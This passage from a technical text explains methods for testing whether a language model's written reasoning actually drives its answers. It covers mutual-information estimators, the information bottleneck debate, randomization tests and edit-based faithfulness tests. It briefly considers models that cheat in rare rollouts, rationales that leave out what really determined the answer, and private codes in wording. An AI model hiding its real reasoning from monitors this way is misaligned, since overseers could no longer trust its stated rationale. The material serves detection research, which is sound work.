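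In the previous section's model with 1,024 equally likely rationales, each with its own program, the true value is 10 bits. If the critic is perfect and the evaluator has 100 shuffled pairs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them match. The average in MINE's second term is then zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the estimate is infinite. Real critics give finite scores, so in practice the estimate is finite but too high. NWJ has no logarithm in its second term and is correct on average for a fixed critic, but individual estimates vary too much to be useful. Here it gives 11.4 bits when no pair matches and −3.3 bits or less when at least one does. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the scores in the exponential, is steadier, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it still greatly overestimated the information when the true value was 8 bits.

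InfoNCE, the guessing game behind the group estimate, also works with a trained critic, and the same ceiling makes it err downwards.

Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE come from image generation. They add noise to an output's embedding in small steps and train a network to estimate the *score*, the direction in which the density of the noisy points rises fastest. The network does this with the rationale and without it. If s_t(o|z) and s_t(o) are the two scores at noise level t, then with a suitable noise schedule

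I(O;Z) = ½ ∫ average of ‖s_t(o|z) − s_t(o)‖² dt

If the rationale says nothing about the output, the two scores are equal at every noise level and the integral is zero.

MINDE can err in either direction. When the true information is high, the scores change very sharply from point to point. *MMG* (2025), which describes a rival diffusion estimator, explains that neural networks tend to smooth out such changes, so MINDE underestimates the information. MINDE also has to start at a noise level slightly above zero, so it misses any information destroyed below that level. With too little data, it overestimates instead. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that mistakes in the two scores add a squared term, which is never negative, to the estimate. On the 4-bit test by Abdelaleem and colleagues, with 16,384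 samples, two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits.

### A limit on what samples can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no future estimator can escape one of these problems. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution, which makes the method *distribution-free*. Then, for any distribution and at least 50 samples, there is a 96% chance or better that the bound it returns is at most

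2 ln N + 5 nats

or 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

The proof compares a distribution that has a very large number of possible values with a simpler one built from it. The simpler distribution keeps the kN² most common values, where k is a constant, and replaces the rest with kN² equally likely values that have the same total probability. In N draws from either distribution, the rare values will almost certainly all be different, so the samples show the same pattern of repeats. But the simpler distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). A method that gives a valid lower bound on entropy for every distribution therefore cannot give one above ln(2kN²) for the simpler distribution's samples. Since the original's samples are indistinguishable from these, the same limit applies to them. It also applies to lower bounds on mutual information, because mutual information never exceeds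 entropy.

The theorem's limit hardly matters for a question with four options, because the answer has at most 2 bits of entropy and the theorem allows a bound of up to 25 bits with 500 samples. Estimates for such answers can still be badly biased for other reasons. The limit does matter for long outputs. If a rationale carried 100 bits about a program, guaranteeing that figure would take about 90 trillion samples. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information. They add that networks trained to maximize such bounds often capture only a few of the things that two images share, because a few are enough to tell a real pair from a random one. A critic trained on rationales and programs could learn only a few shared details for the same reason.

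McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit, ln N, for someone who knows one of two distributions exactly but can only sample from the other. An evaluator with token probabilities is nearly in that position. They can calculate how likely any rationale and output are together, but not how likely the output is overall. The group estimate also cannot exceed ln N.

The theorem rules out guarantees, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating information the way usable information is calculated, as the difference between the losses of two trained readers. Each loss overestimates the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low, but the method does not prevent large estimates.

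### Tests with known answers

Researchers compare estimators on data whose true mutual information they know. Foresti and colleagues start with pairs of variables with known mutual information and apply an invertible transformation to each variable separately, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. They also make pairs from real images. In one set, the two images share only their class, such as the digit they show, and in another they share a brightness setting. They compare seven estimators, including KSG, MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and MINDE.

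The table gives the errors in bits on the image pairs. The embeddings come from a network that had learned to classify the photographs.

| Data and true information | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digit images, same class, 3.3 bits | Too slow | 0.58 | 1.96 | Too slow | 0.74 |
| Raw digit images, related brightness, 7.2 bits | Too slow | 3.3 | 5.0 | Too slow | 1.3 |
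| Photographs as 16 numbers, same class, 3.3 bits | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Photographs as 512 numbers, same class, 3.3 bits | Too slow | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Failed |

No estimator was best in every setting. KSG and related estimators did best on artificial data with few dimensions, and they took much less computation than the neural methods. Critic-based estimators still worked well with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low. MINDE scaled best to high mutual information in many dimensions, but it needed the most data.

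An estimator that does well on one dataset may do worse on similar data. In 64 dimensions, MINDE recovered about 144 of 185 bits when the variables were normally distributed. It recovered only 72 when Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to be uniformly distributed, which changes neither the dependence nor the information. Estimators of every kind had trouble with rare events, because networks fail to learn the rare part of the distribution and leave out its information. This makes them poorly suited to detecting a model that cheats once in a thousand rollouts.

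Neither this benchmark nor the one by Abdelaleem and colleagues includes rationales. To test an estimator on text, an evaluator can build a benchmark with rationales, for example by choosing one of four answers at random, instructing a model to argue for it, and then changing a known share of the recorded answers.

### Subsampling and extrapolation

Since no estimator is reliable on all data, Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a way to check from the data whether an estimate can be trusted. They split the samples into m equal parts, estimate the information from each part, and average the estimates, for every m from 1 to 10. If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the averages lie on a straight line when plotted against m, and extending the line to m = 0 gives the value for infinite data. In the 10-by-10 table, the average is 0.117 bits for the full 500 samples and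 about 0.234 bits for two halves, so the line reaches zero, the correct value, at m = 0. With ten parts, each part has only 50 samples for 100 cells, and the averages depart from the straight line.

The protocol drops the smallest parts when the line bends too much. If the line is still bent with only five sizes left, the evaluator reports "estimation unreliable" instead of a number. For estimators with a critic, the evaluator trains past the point where the estimate on held-out data peaks, then goes back to that point and reports the estimate on the training data, because the held-out estimate tends to be too low. The evaluator also increases the number of dimensions in which the critic compares the two sides until the estimate stops rising.

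LMI compresses each side separately before estimating the information, and GAN-DIME is a recent method related to MINE. The results below, in bits, are from the 4-bit test with 500 numbers on each side.

| Estimator | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the protocol | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE, conditional version | Failed | 131 |
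| MINDE, joint version | Failed | 412 |

Getting within 0.1 bits of the true value from 256 samples is remarkable, though the estimate from the larger sample is too low by three times its error bar. On pairs of noisy digit images that share 3.3 bits of information, the protocol gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

These successes depend on low-dimensional structure, meaning that the dependence runs through a few hidden variables even if the data have 500 dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables instead of ten, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information even with around 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, its estimate stayed far below the true value. Each of the 500 variables carries less than a hundredth of a bit, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In a simplified model, the number of samples needed just to detect the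 dependence grows with the square of the number of hidden variables.

Four-option answers meet this condition automatically. Everything a rationale reveals about such an answer is contained in three numbers, the probabilities of three of the options, which determine the fourth. A critic still has to learn to extract those numbers from the text. No such argument applies to a program of several hundred lines, and the condition may well fail there.

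An estimate can also be wrong when the line is straight. GAN-DIME with 256 samples passed the test for straightness but gave 1.14 bits instead of 4, which led Abdelaleem and colleagues to add a check that the points do not fall on one side of the line. The problem is worse for estimates that have reached a ceiling. When every rationale is unique, the plug-in estimate for a balanced four-option answer is about 2 bits in the full sample, in each half and in each tenth. The line is therefore flat and extrapolates to about 2 bits, even if the rationales are irrelevant.

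### The effect of embedding the text

By the data processing inequality, replacing a text with its embedding cannot add information about the output, and it usually loses some. For example, an embedding might assign nearly the same vector to "this was a forest" and "this was not a forest". But the benchmark results show why evaluators use embeddings anyway. Critics did poorly on raw digit images. They failed completely on uncompressed photographs, according to Foresti and colleagues, but did almost perfectly on compressed ones.

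Lost information can then lower the estimate while the estimator's bias raises it. Suppose an embedding in the first fossil example loses as much information as the faulty summarizer did, leaving 0.173 of the original text's 0.278 bits. The evaluator groups the embeddings into ten clusters and counts how often each cluster occurs with each of the two answers in 50 rollouts. The bias is 9/100 nats, or 0.13 bits, so the estimate averages about 0.30 bits, more than the original text contains.

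So an estimate from embeddings, which lose information, is guaranteed to be conservative only if it is itself a valid lower bound on the information between the embeddings. An embedding trained on the same rollouts adds further upward error because it can memorize which rationale came with which output, so evaluators should train it on separate rollouts.

### Testing for dependence without measuring it

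Often the evaluator needs to know only whether the rationale and output depend on each other at all, and there are better methods for testing this than for measuring how strong the dependence is.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, compares similarities. The evaluator chooses one function that measures how similar two rationales are and another that does the same for outputs, and applies them to every pair of rollouts. From each similarity, one subtracts the averages of its row and column and adds the overall average. Writing K_ij and L_ij for the results for rationales and outputs,

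HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K_ij L_ij

The value is high when rollouts with unusually similar rationales also have unusually similar outputs. For suitable similarity functions, the true HSIC is zero exactly when rationales and outputs are independent. *Distance correlation*, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov proposed in 2007, makes the same comparison using distances instead of similarities and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

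Both are biased. With a fixed number of samples, the ordinary distance correlation between independent variables approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The usual remedy is a *permutation test*. The evaluator shuffles the outputs among the rollouts to remove any dependence, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator rejects independence. The bias doesn't invalidate the test because it affects the shuffled data just as much. This works for any statistic, including the mutual-information estimates above. In the 10-by-10 table, an estimate of 0.117 bits would fall in the middle of the shuffled values.

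The evaluator needs to test independence given the prompt, because a test that shuffles over all prompts would reject independence even in the common-cause model, where the rationale has no effect on the decision.

Shah and Peters proved in 2020, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, that no test of conditional independence works in general for continuous variables. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which it holds, then the test also rejects at most 5% of the time when it doesn't hold, whatever the true dependence, which is no better than rejecting at random.

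To see why, suppose a log contains 10,000 different prompts with one rollout each, and the answer agrees with the rationale every time. The answer may depend on the rationale, or some obscure feature of each prompt may determine both. The log can't distinguish these explanations because each prompt occurs only once, so we never see what else the model might have written for it. Ordinary tests get around this by assuming that the conditioning variable's influence is simple enough to learn, which is hard to justify when that variable is a prompt of several thousand words.

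### Sampling fresh rationales

An evaluator can sample new rationales from a language model by sending the same prompt again. This makes it possible to use the *conditional randomization test* (Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv, 2018), which requires only the ability to sample from the distribution of the rationale given the prompt. The test assumes nothing about how the output depends on the prompt.

1. Collect one rollout for each of many prompts.
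2. For each prompt, have the model write M fresh rationales with the same settings. Together these make M fresh sets, each with one new rationale per prompt.
3. Choose a statistic that measures how well rationales fit outputs, such as the average log-probability that a trained reader gives to the output.
4. Calculate the statistic for the original rationales, then for each fresh set paired with the original outputs.
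5. The p-value is (1 + the number of fresh sets that score at least as high as the original)/(M + 1).

If the output is independent of the rationale given the prompt, the original rationale is one more draw from the same distribution as the fresh ones. The original set is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the M + 1 sets, apart from ties, which make the test more conservative. The false positive rate at a p-value threshold of 0.05 is therefore at most 5%, for any number of prompts and any statistic, however biased. A poor statistic does make the test more likely to miss real dependence.

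In the coin model, 20 rollouts give 20 matches between rationale and answer, while a set of fresh rationales gives about ten. With 99 fresh sets, the p-value is almost certainly 0.01, the lowest possible. In the common-cause model, the fresh rationales repeat the original hint, so all the sets tie and the p-value is 1. It is also 1 in the relay model and under greedy decoding, because the rationale never varies for a given prompt. Like I(O;Z|X), the test can't detect whether the answer depends on the rationale in these cases.

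An evaluator who already has several rollouts per prompt can instead shuffle the rationales among each prompt's rollouts. This is valid for the same reason and requires no further sampling. A group of 16 rollouts from the previous section would be enough.

The error rate holds only if the fresh rationales come from the same distribution as the originals. This condition fails if the provider updates its model between the two rounds of sampling, or if a filter keeps only some of the original rollouts. For an agent, the evaluator has to restore every file and tool result the model had read. The evaluator must also train the reader in step 3 on other rollouts, because training it on the original ones may bias it toward their rationales.

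A low p-value doesn't measure how strong the dependence is, because with enough prompts the test can detect even a hundredth of a bit. But for a visible chain of thought with a complete record of the prompt, any dependence between the text and the output given the prompt means the text influences the output. The test can establish this influence through an interface that returns only text.

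## The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers have already argued at length about whether a mutual-information score described a neural network or the way someone had measured it. The dispute concerned the internal layers of small networks, not written rationales. It began with a claim about why networks do well on examples they have not seen, and much of it was about how to estimate mutual information.

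### The objective and the claim

The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a method for compressing data while keeping what matters for some purpose. Let X be an input, A its correct label, and T a compressed version of X. The method looks for the T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;A)

The first term is the information that T keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the label. β is the most bits about the input worth keeping for each bit about the label. Suppose the input is 12 random bits and the label is the first of them. With β = 2, copying the whole input gives 12 − 2 = 10, while keeping only the first bit gives 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest possible value. With β below 1, the best choice is to keep nothing.

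In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed treating each hidden layer of a network as such a T. Each layer is then a point on the *information plane*, a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;A) on the vertical, and the point moves as the network trains.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked these points in a network whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out, or *saturates*, at −1 and 1. The network was trained to sort the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits into two classes. To calculate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each unit's activation with its bin, and counted the combinations over all 4,096 inputs. They did this for 50 networks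 with different starting weights. Because the count covered every possible input, it avoided the sampling bias described in the previous section, and the result depended only on the choice of bins.

During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of training, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. At first, different batches mostly produced similar adjustments, but after about 350 epochs the differences between batches were much larger than the average adjustment. From then on, they argued, the weights move at random among settings that fit the data about equally well, which erases details of the input that don't matter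 for the label. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of *overfitting*, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

One of their own results fits this badly, because networks trained on only 5% of the inputs lost information about the label as they compressed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the overfitting in that case largely to compression. They left open whether the findings would hold for larger problems. For a standard set of handwritten digits, they confirmed the change in the adjustments but did not measure the information.

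### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original plots with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which was already more common in practice. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They sorted the activations into 100 bins between the lowest and highest values. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still did well on new data. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, using an estimator that adds noise to the activations instead of binning them. Softsign, which saturates at both ends but more gradually than tanh, produced modest compression.

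"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" explains the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single unit. When the unit's weight is small, its activations lie near zero and fill only a few bins. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once the weight is large, tanh pushes nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, into the two end bins, and the information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading.

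To test whether random batches caused the compression, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed as before. The change from consistent to inconsistent adjustments also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress.

Compression did not go together with generalization either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but overfitted. Networks with no activation function did not compress, and some generalized well while others overfitted badly.

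In another experiment, 30 of a linear network's 100 inputs affected the correct answer and 70 were pure noise. Total information about the input rose during training, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs fell after an initial rise. The network was discarding irrelevant detail, as the theory predicts, but it did so while it was still learning the relevant inputs, so the total did not show it.

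### Information that is infinite or constant

Amjad and Geiger (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They prove that if the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights in networks with tanh and several other common functions. A real number has infinitely many digits, and the sum a tanh unit receives can be recovered exactly from its output. If the inputs come from a finite list, I(X;T) can change only when two inputs start or stop producing exactly the same activations. With tanh this almost never happens, so I(X;T) stays at the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 strings, throughout training. ReLU can lose information because it maps every negative sum to zero.

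In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall in the original plots must have come from estimation errors. When they made the bins narrower, the curves for the original network approached a constant 12 bits.

A single tanh unit can show the effect. Suppose it has four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and training raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 2. The four activations are different at every weight, so the true information stays at 2 bits. The last three columns give the information in bits after binning.

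| Weight | Activations | True information | Bins of width 1 | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.100, ±0.197 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | ±0.462, ±0.762 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.999 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The unit seems to fit and then compress with bins of width 0.5, but does neither with wider or narrower bins. Narrow bins only delay the effect, though. At a weight of 3, the two positive activations are 0.995 and 0.99999, which share a bin even at width 0.01.

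Saxe and colleagues saw the same thing in the full network. They kept the number of bins manageable but spaced them evenly over each unit's input instead of its output, which makes the bins much narrower where the output is near −1 or 1. With these bins, compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the last and smallest ones lost information, near the end of training. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, they attribute the original claims to the assumptions researchers make to get a finite value for mutual information.

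Amjad and Geiger raise a further problem, which no estimator could fix. Any one-to-one relabelling of the activations leaves both information terms unchanged. Two networks can therefore have identical scores even when a simple threshold recovers the answer from one network's activations and only a complicated rule recovers it from the other's. Usable information was designed to capture this difference.

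### Replies and better measurements

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* how the two sides argued publicly while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group later found compression in that ReLU network using its own estimator.

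The complaint about estimation had some merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers them all, a layer with small activations may fall entirely into the lowest bin. They chose bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. With this method, some ReLU networks compressed before fitting, some only fitted, and some did neither, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. The average over 50 networks was nearly flat, so averaging can hide compression in individual networks. Networks with several other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends did compress on average. Penalizing large weights made ReLU networks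 compress strongly and kept them from overfitting, but across networks only compression in the output layer correlated with generalization.

The analyst still adds adaptive bins afterwards. Goldfeld and colleagues instead put random noise into the network itself, during training and use, so that a layer loses small differences between its inputs. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights. Moderate noise hardly changed performance on handwritten digits. The network made an average of 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5. A review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), stresses that the network must train with the noisy activations for the measure to describe the system.

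The noisy version of the original tanh network did compress. Goldfeld and colleagues traced this to clustering, in which inputs from the same class have activations so close together that the noise blurs them. They illustrate it with one unit and four inputs, three in one class and one in the other. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the information rises as the four activations separate, then falls in two steps as the three from the same class merge. With much more noise, those three are never distinguishable and the information only rises. Making noise part of the network therefore makes the information meaningful, but the noise level still determines whether compression appears.

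Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the same network with a constraint on its weights that kept the units from saturating. Compression almost vanished, and the network generalized slightly better, with 98% accuracy on new data instead of 97%. In the unconstrained network, the loss on new data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. They interpreted the old plots as showing clustering, a real change in the networks that binning detects even though it doesn't estimate the information.

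Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks in which every activation could take only 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly. In the original task, the output layer fitted and then compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. These results support part of each side's case, since compression is not always an artefact of binning but is not a general feature of training either.

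They also repeated the original measurement on ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got visibly different plots. With 30 bins, the ReLU results violated the data processing inequality, because later layers seemed to have more information about the label than earlier ones. Anyone who estimates information along a chain of steps can easily check for such violations.

Even exact calculation is of little use when a layer's information stays at its maximum. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative results only by forcing everything through a layer of two units, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but their information stayed at the maximum throughout. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in a digit classifier, yet every layer stayed close to the maximum of 13.3 bits because almost every one of the 10,000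 images produced its own combination of bins.

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, summarized the digit images and the layers' activations as four numbers each to reduce their size before estimating the information. Their network also had built-in noise. They found no clear large-scale compression phase, only several shorter rises and falls, whose number seemed to differ between layers. The first compression began when the network's error started to fall faster, whereas in the original account compression comes after most of the error has gone. They also proved that, for any amount of information between two variables, the summary that best reconstructs the data can keep none of it, because the details that matter for the other variable may be small.

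### Where the dispute stands

It is now fairly well established that binning a deterministic network's activations after the fact does not estimate its true I(X;T), and that a network can generalize well without compressing. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for a compression phase inconclusive and says many earlier analyses are too unreliable to show even whether the phase exists. Its experiments, on networks with two-valued units, do not support treating compression as a sign of better generalization. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimation.

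Researchers still disagree about how common compression is in larger networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, an image classifier far larger than the original network. But Shwartz-Ziv's later study of infinitely wide networks with Alexander Alemi, which is part of the dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022), found no compression phase, according to Lorenzen and colleagues.

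Some recent work still starts from the original account. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares the timing of compression with that of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the bottleneck to the training of language models, while acknowledging doubts about how general the two phases are. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the objective and reports clear compression where the standard version shows none. The redefined quantity may be a better measure, but this result can't settle whether the original quantity falls during training.

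Compression also has theoretical support. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that generalization error is at most on the order of √((I(X;T) + 1)/n) for n independent training examples. The bound therefore guarantees good generalization when I(X;T) is low and there are enough examples. It doesn't determine whether a model with high I(X;T) will generalize well or badly, and it sets no limit on the error of a deterministic network for which I(X;T) is infinite.

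### Resolution and noise in tests of rationales

Text is discrete, so a rationale of limited length can carry only finite information. But long rationales behave like the wide layers of the digit classifiers, because nearly every one is unique. Suppose an evaluator measures I(X;Z) for 1,000 prompts with one fixed rationale each. If all the rationales differ, the result is about 10 bits regardless of their content. If the evaluator first sorts them into ten equally common types, the result is 3.3 bits. If further training makes the model's style more uniform, so that the rationales fall evenly into two of those types, the sorted result drops to 1 bit, and a plot of it would show compression. The full texts would all still differ, so measuring them without sorting would still give about 10 bits.

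The score for influence on the output also depends on how the rationales are sorted. In the coin model, each rationale supports either forest or desert, and the answer follows it. Sorting the rationales by conclusion gives I(O;Z|X) = 1 bit, while sorting them by topic gives zero because they are all about fossils. Both calculations are correct, so an evaluator who uses types, clusters or embeddings should repeat the measurement at several levels of detail and be wary of any trend that appears at only one.

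Greedy decoding forces I(O;Z|X) to be zero, and this value is as uninformative as the constant 12 bits in the tanh network, since both follow from the lack of randomness. The remedy in both cases is to add noise, provided that the noise is part of the system being measured. Sampling at a temperature above zero meets this condition if users also receive sampled answers. If the product decodes greedily, a score from sampled rollouts describes a related system rather than the product itself, just as Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks are only stand-ins for ordinary ones.

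### Bottleneck objectives for written reasoning

Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, apply the bottleneck to a model's chain of thought. They want reasoning that is informative about the correct answer but general enough to carry over between prompts. *IIB-LPO* (2026) writes this objective out. In the notation used here, with A for the correct answer, training should minimize

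I(X;Z) − β I(Z;A)

Neither term contains the model's output O. When each question in a set has one correct answer, a rationale that only restates its question can still maximize the second term, because the question determines the answer. The first term penalizes such a rationale because it also identifies the prompt.

The same penalty could work against oversight. Suppose a random half of the prompts mention a professor's opinion, and the opinion is unrelated to the correct answer. A rationale that reports the opinion whenever it appears carries one more bit about the prompt than a rationale that never does. It predicts the correct answer no better, so the objective favours the rationale that omits the opinion, even if the opinion determined the model's output.

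The objective developers train on is further from mutual information. Lei and colleagues use an approximation that adjusts the entropy of each token according to its *advantage*, a reinforcement-learning estimate of how much better than expected that choice turned out. It requires changing one line of code, adds no computation, and improved accuracy and stability on several mathematics benchmarks. Those gains show that the method helps training, but not that the reasoning carries more information about the output.

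*IIB-LPO* instead scores each token as H − 2H_A, where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities given the question and the text so far, and H_A is the same entropy when the model also has the correct answer. A token with 1 bit of entropy scores 0.6 if the answer reduces that to 0.2 bits, and −1 if the answer makes no difference. The score therefore rewards text that is hard to predict without the answer but easy to predict with it. A real derivation may score well, but so may an argument that the model composes to justify an answer it already has.

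*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) measures how much information the reasoning Z adds about the answer A beyond the question X, so reasoning gets no credit for restating the question. But when the question determines the correct answer, this quantity, I(Z;A|X), is zero. In practice, the method can then increase only usable information about that answer, which the step-by-step scores of Ton and colleagues also measure.

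## Changing the rationale and watching the output

In the fixed-text and relay models, the answer depends on the rationale even though I(O;Z|X) is zero. The measure is zero because the model never writes a rationale that would lead to a different answer to the same prompt. An experimenter can still test for the dependence by editing a rationale, giving it back to the model and recording the new output.

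Take a question from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn? A model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain, that 9 × 2 = 18, and that the answer is therefore 18. Researchers mostly use five edits:

| Edit | Applied to Janet's eggs | What a changed answer suggests |
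|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after "9 eggs remain" and ask for the answer | The later steps matter |
| Step deletion | Remove "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and keep the rest | The step matters even when the others are present |
| Inserted error | Change the 9 to an 8 | The answer follows the stated number |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps without changing their meaning | The exact wording carries information |
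| Filler | Replace the whole text with dots | The content matters, not just the length |

### Total, direct and mediated effects

*Mediation analysis* separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect, using definitions Judea Pearl gave in 2001. Let x be the fossil question and x′ the same question with the professor's hint that the answer is "forest". Let F(a,b) be the probability that the model answers "forest" when it reads prompt a followed by a rationale it wrote for prompt b.

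- The *total effect* of the hint is F(x′,x′) − F(x,x). Both the prompt and the rationale change.
- The *direct effect* is F(x′,x) − F(x,x). The prompt gains the hint, but the rationale is one the model wrote without it.
- The *mediated effect*, also called the indirect effect, is F(x,x′) − F(x,x). The prompt has no hint, but the rationale is one the model wrote with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities of answering forest are:

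| | Rationale written without the hint | Rationale written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The total effect is 0.7, the direct effect 0.1 and the mediated effect 0.2. The remaining 0.4 arises because the hint and the rationale reinforce each other. If the experimenter leaves the hint in the prompt and replaces only the rationale, the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, so the mediated effect is 0.6. Both 0.2 and 0.6 are correct, so a report of a mediated effect has to state which prompt the experimenter held fixed.

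Medical researchers can't give a patient one drug together with the body's reaction to another, so they need strong assumptions to estimate these effects. With a language model, an experimenter can sample rationales for one prompt and paste them after a different prompt. The combined text may still read oddly if, for example, the rationale mentions a professor who isn't in the prompt.

Most editing tests keep the prompt fixed and compare p(o|x,do(z)) with p(o|x,do(z*)), where z* is the edited rationale. This shows whether the rationale affects the output for that prompt, but not how much of the prompt's influence passes through it.

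### The original tests

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The study used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 rationales for each question, averaging four sentences each.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cuts each rationale after every sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and plots how often this answer matches the one given after the full rationale. The area over that curve is zero if the answer never changes, and it grows if the answer settles late. The paper also tests inserted errors. Another model rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model rewrites the rest of the rationale before answering.

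| Questions | Area over curve, truncation | Area over curve, inserted error | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

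The rationale changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra but fewer than 10% in school science. It also changed many answers on the logic questions but hardly improved accuracy there, and it lowered accuracy on text completion.

Replacing the rationale with dots never raised accuracy, so this model gained nothing from extra length alone, unlike the invented filler model. Paraphrasing also made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a private code in the wording. The paraphrasing model didn't see the question, so it could not add reasoning of its own. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each rationale and let the tested model write the rest, because the end nearly always states the answer.

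They stress that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. The tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness, but nobody knows whether the list of kinds is complete.

### What an unchanged answer can hide

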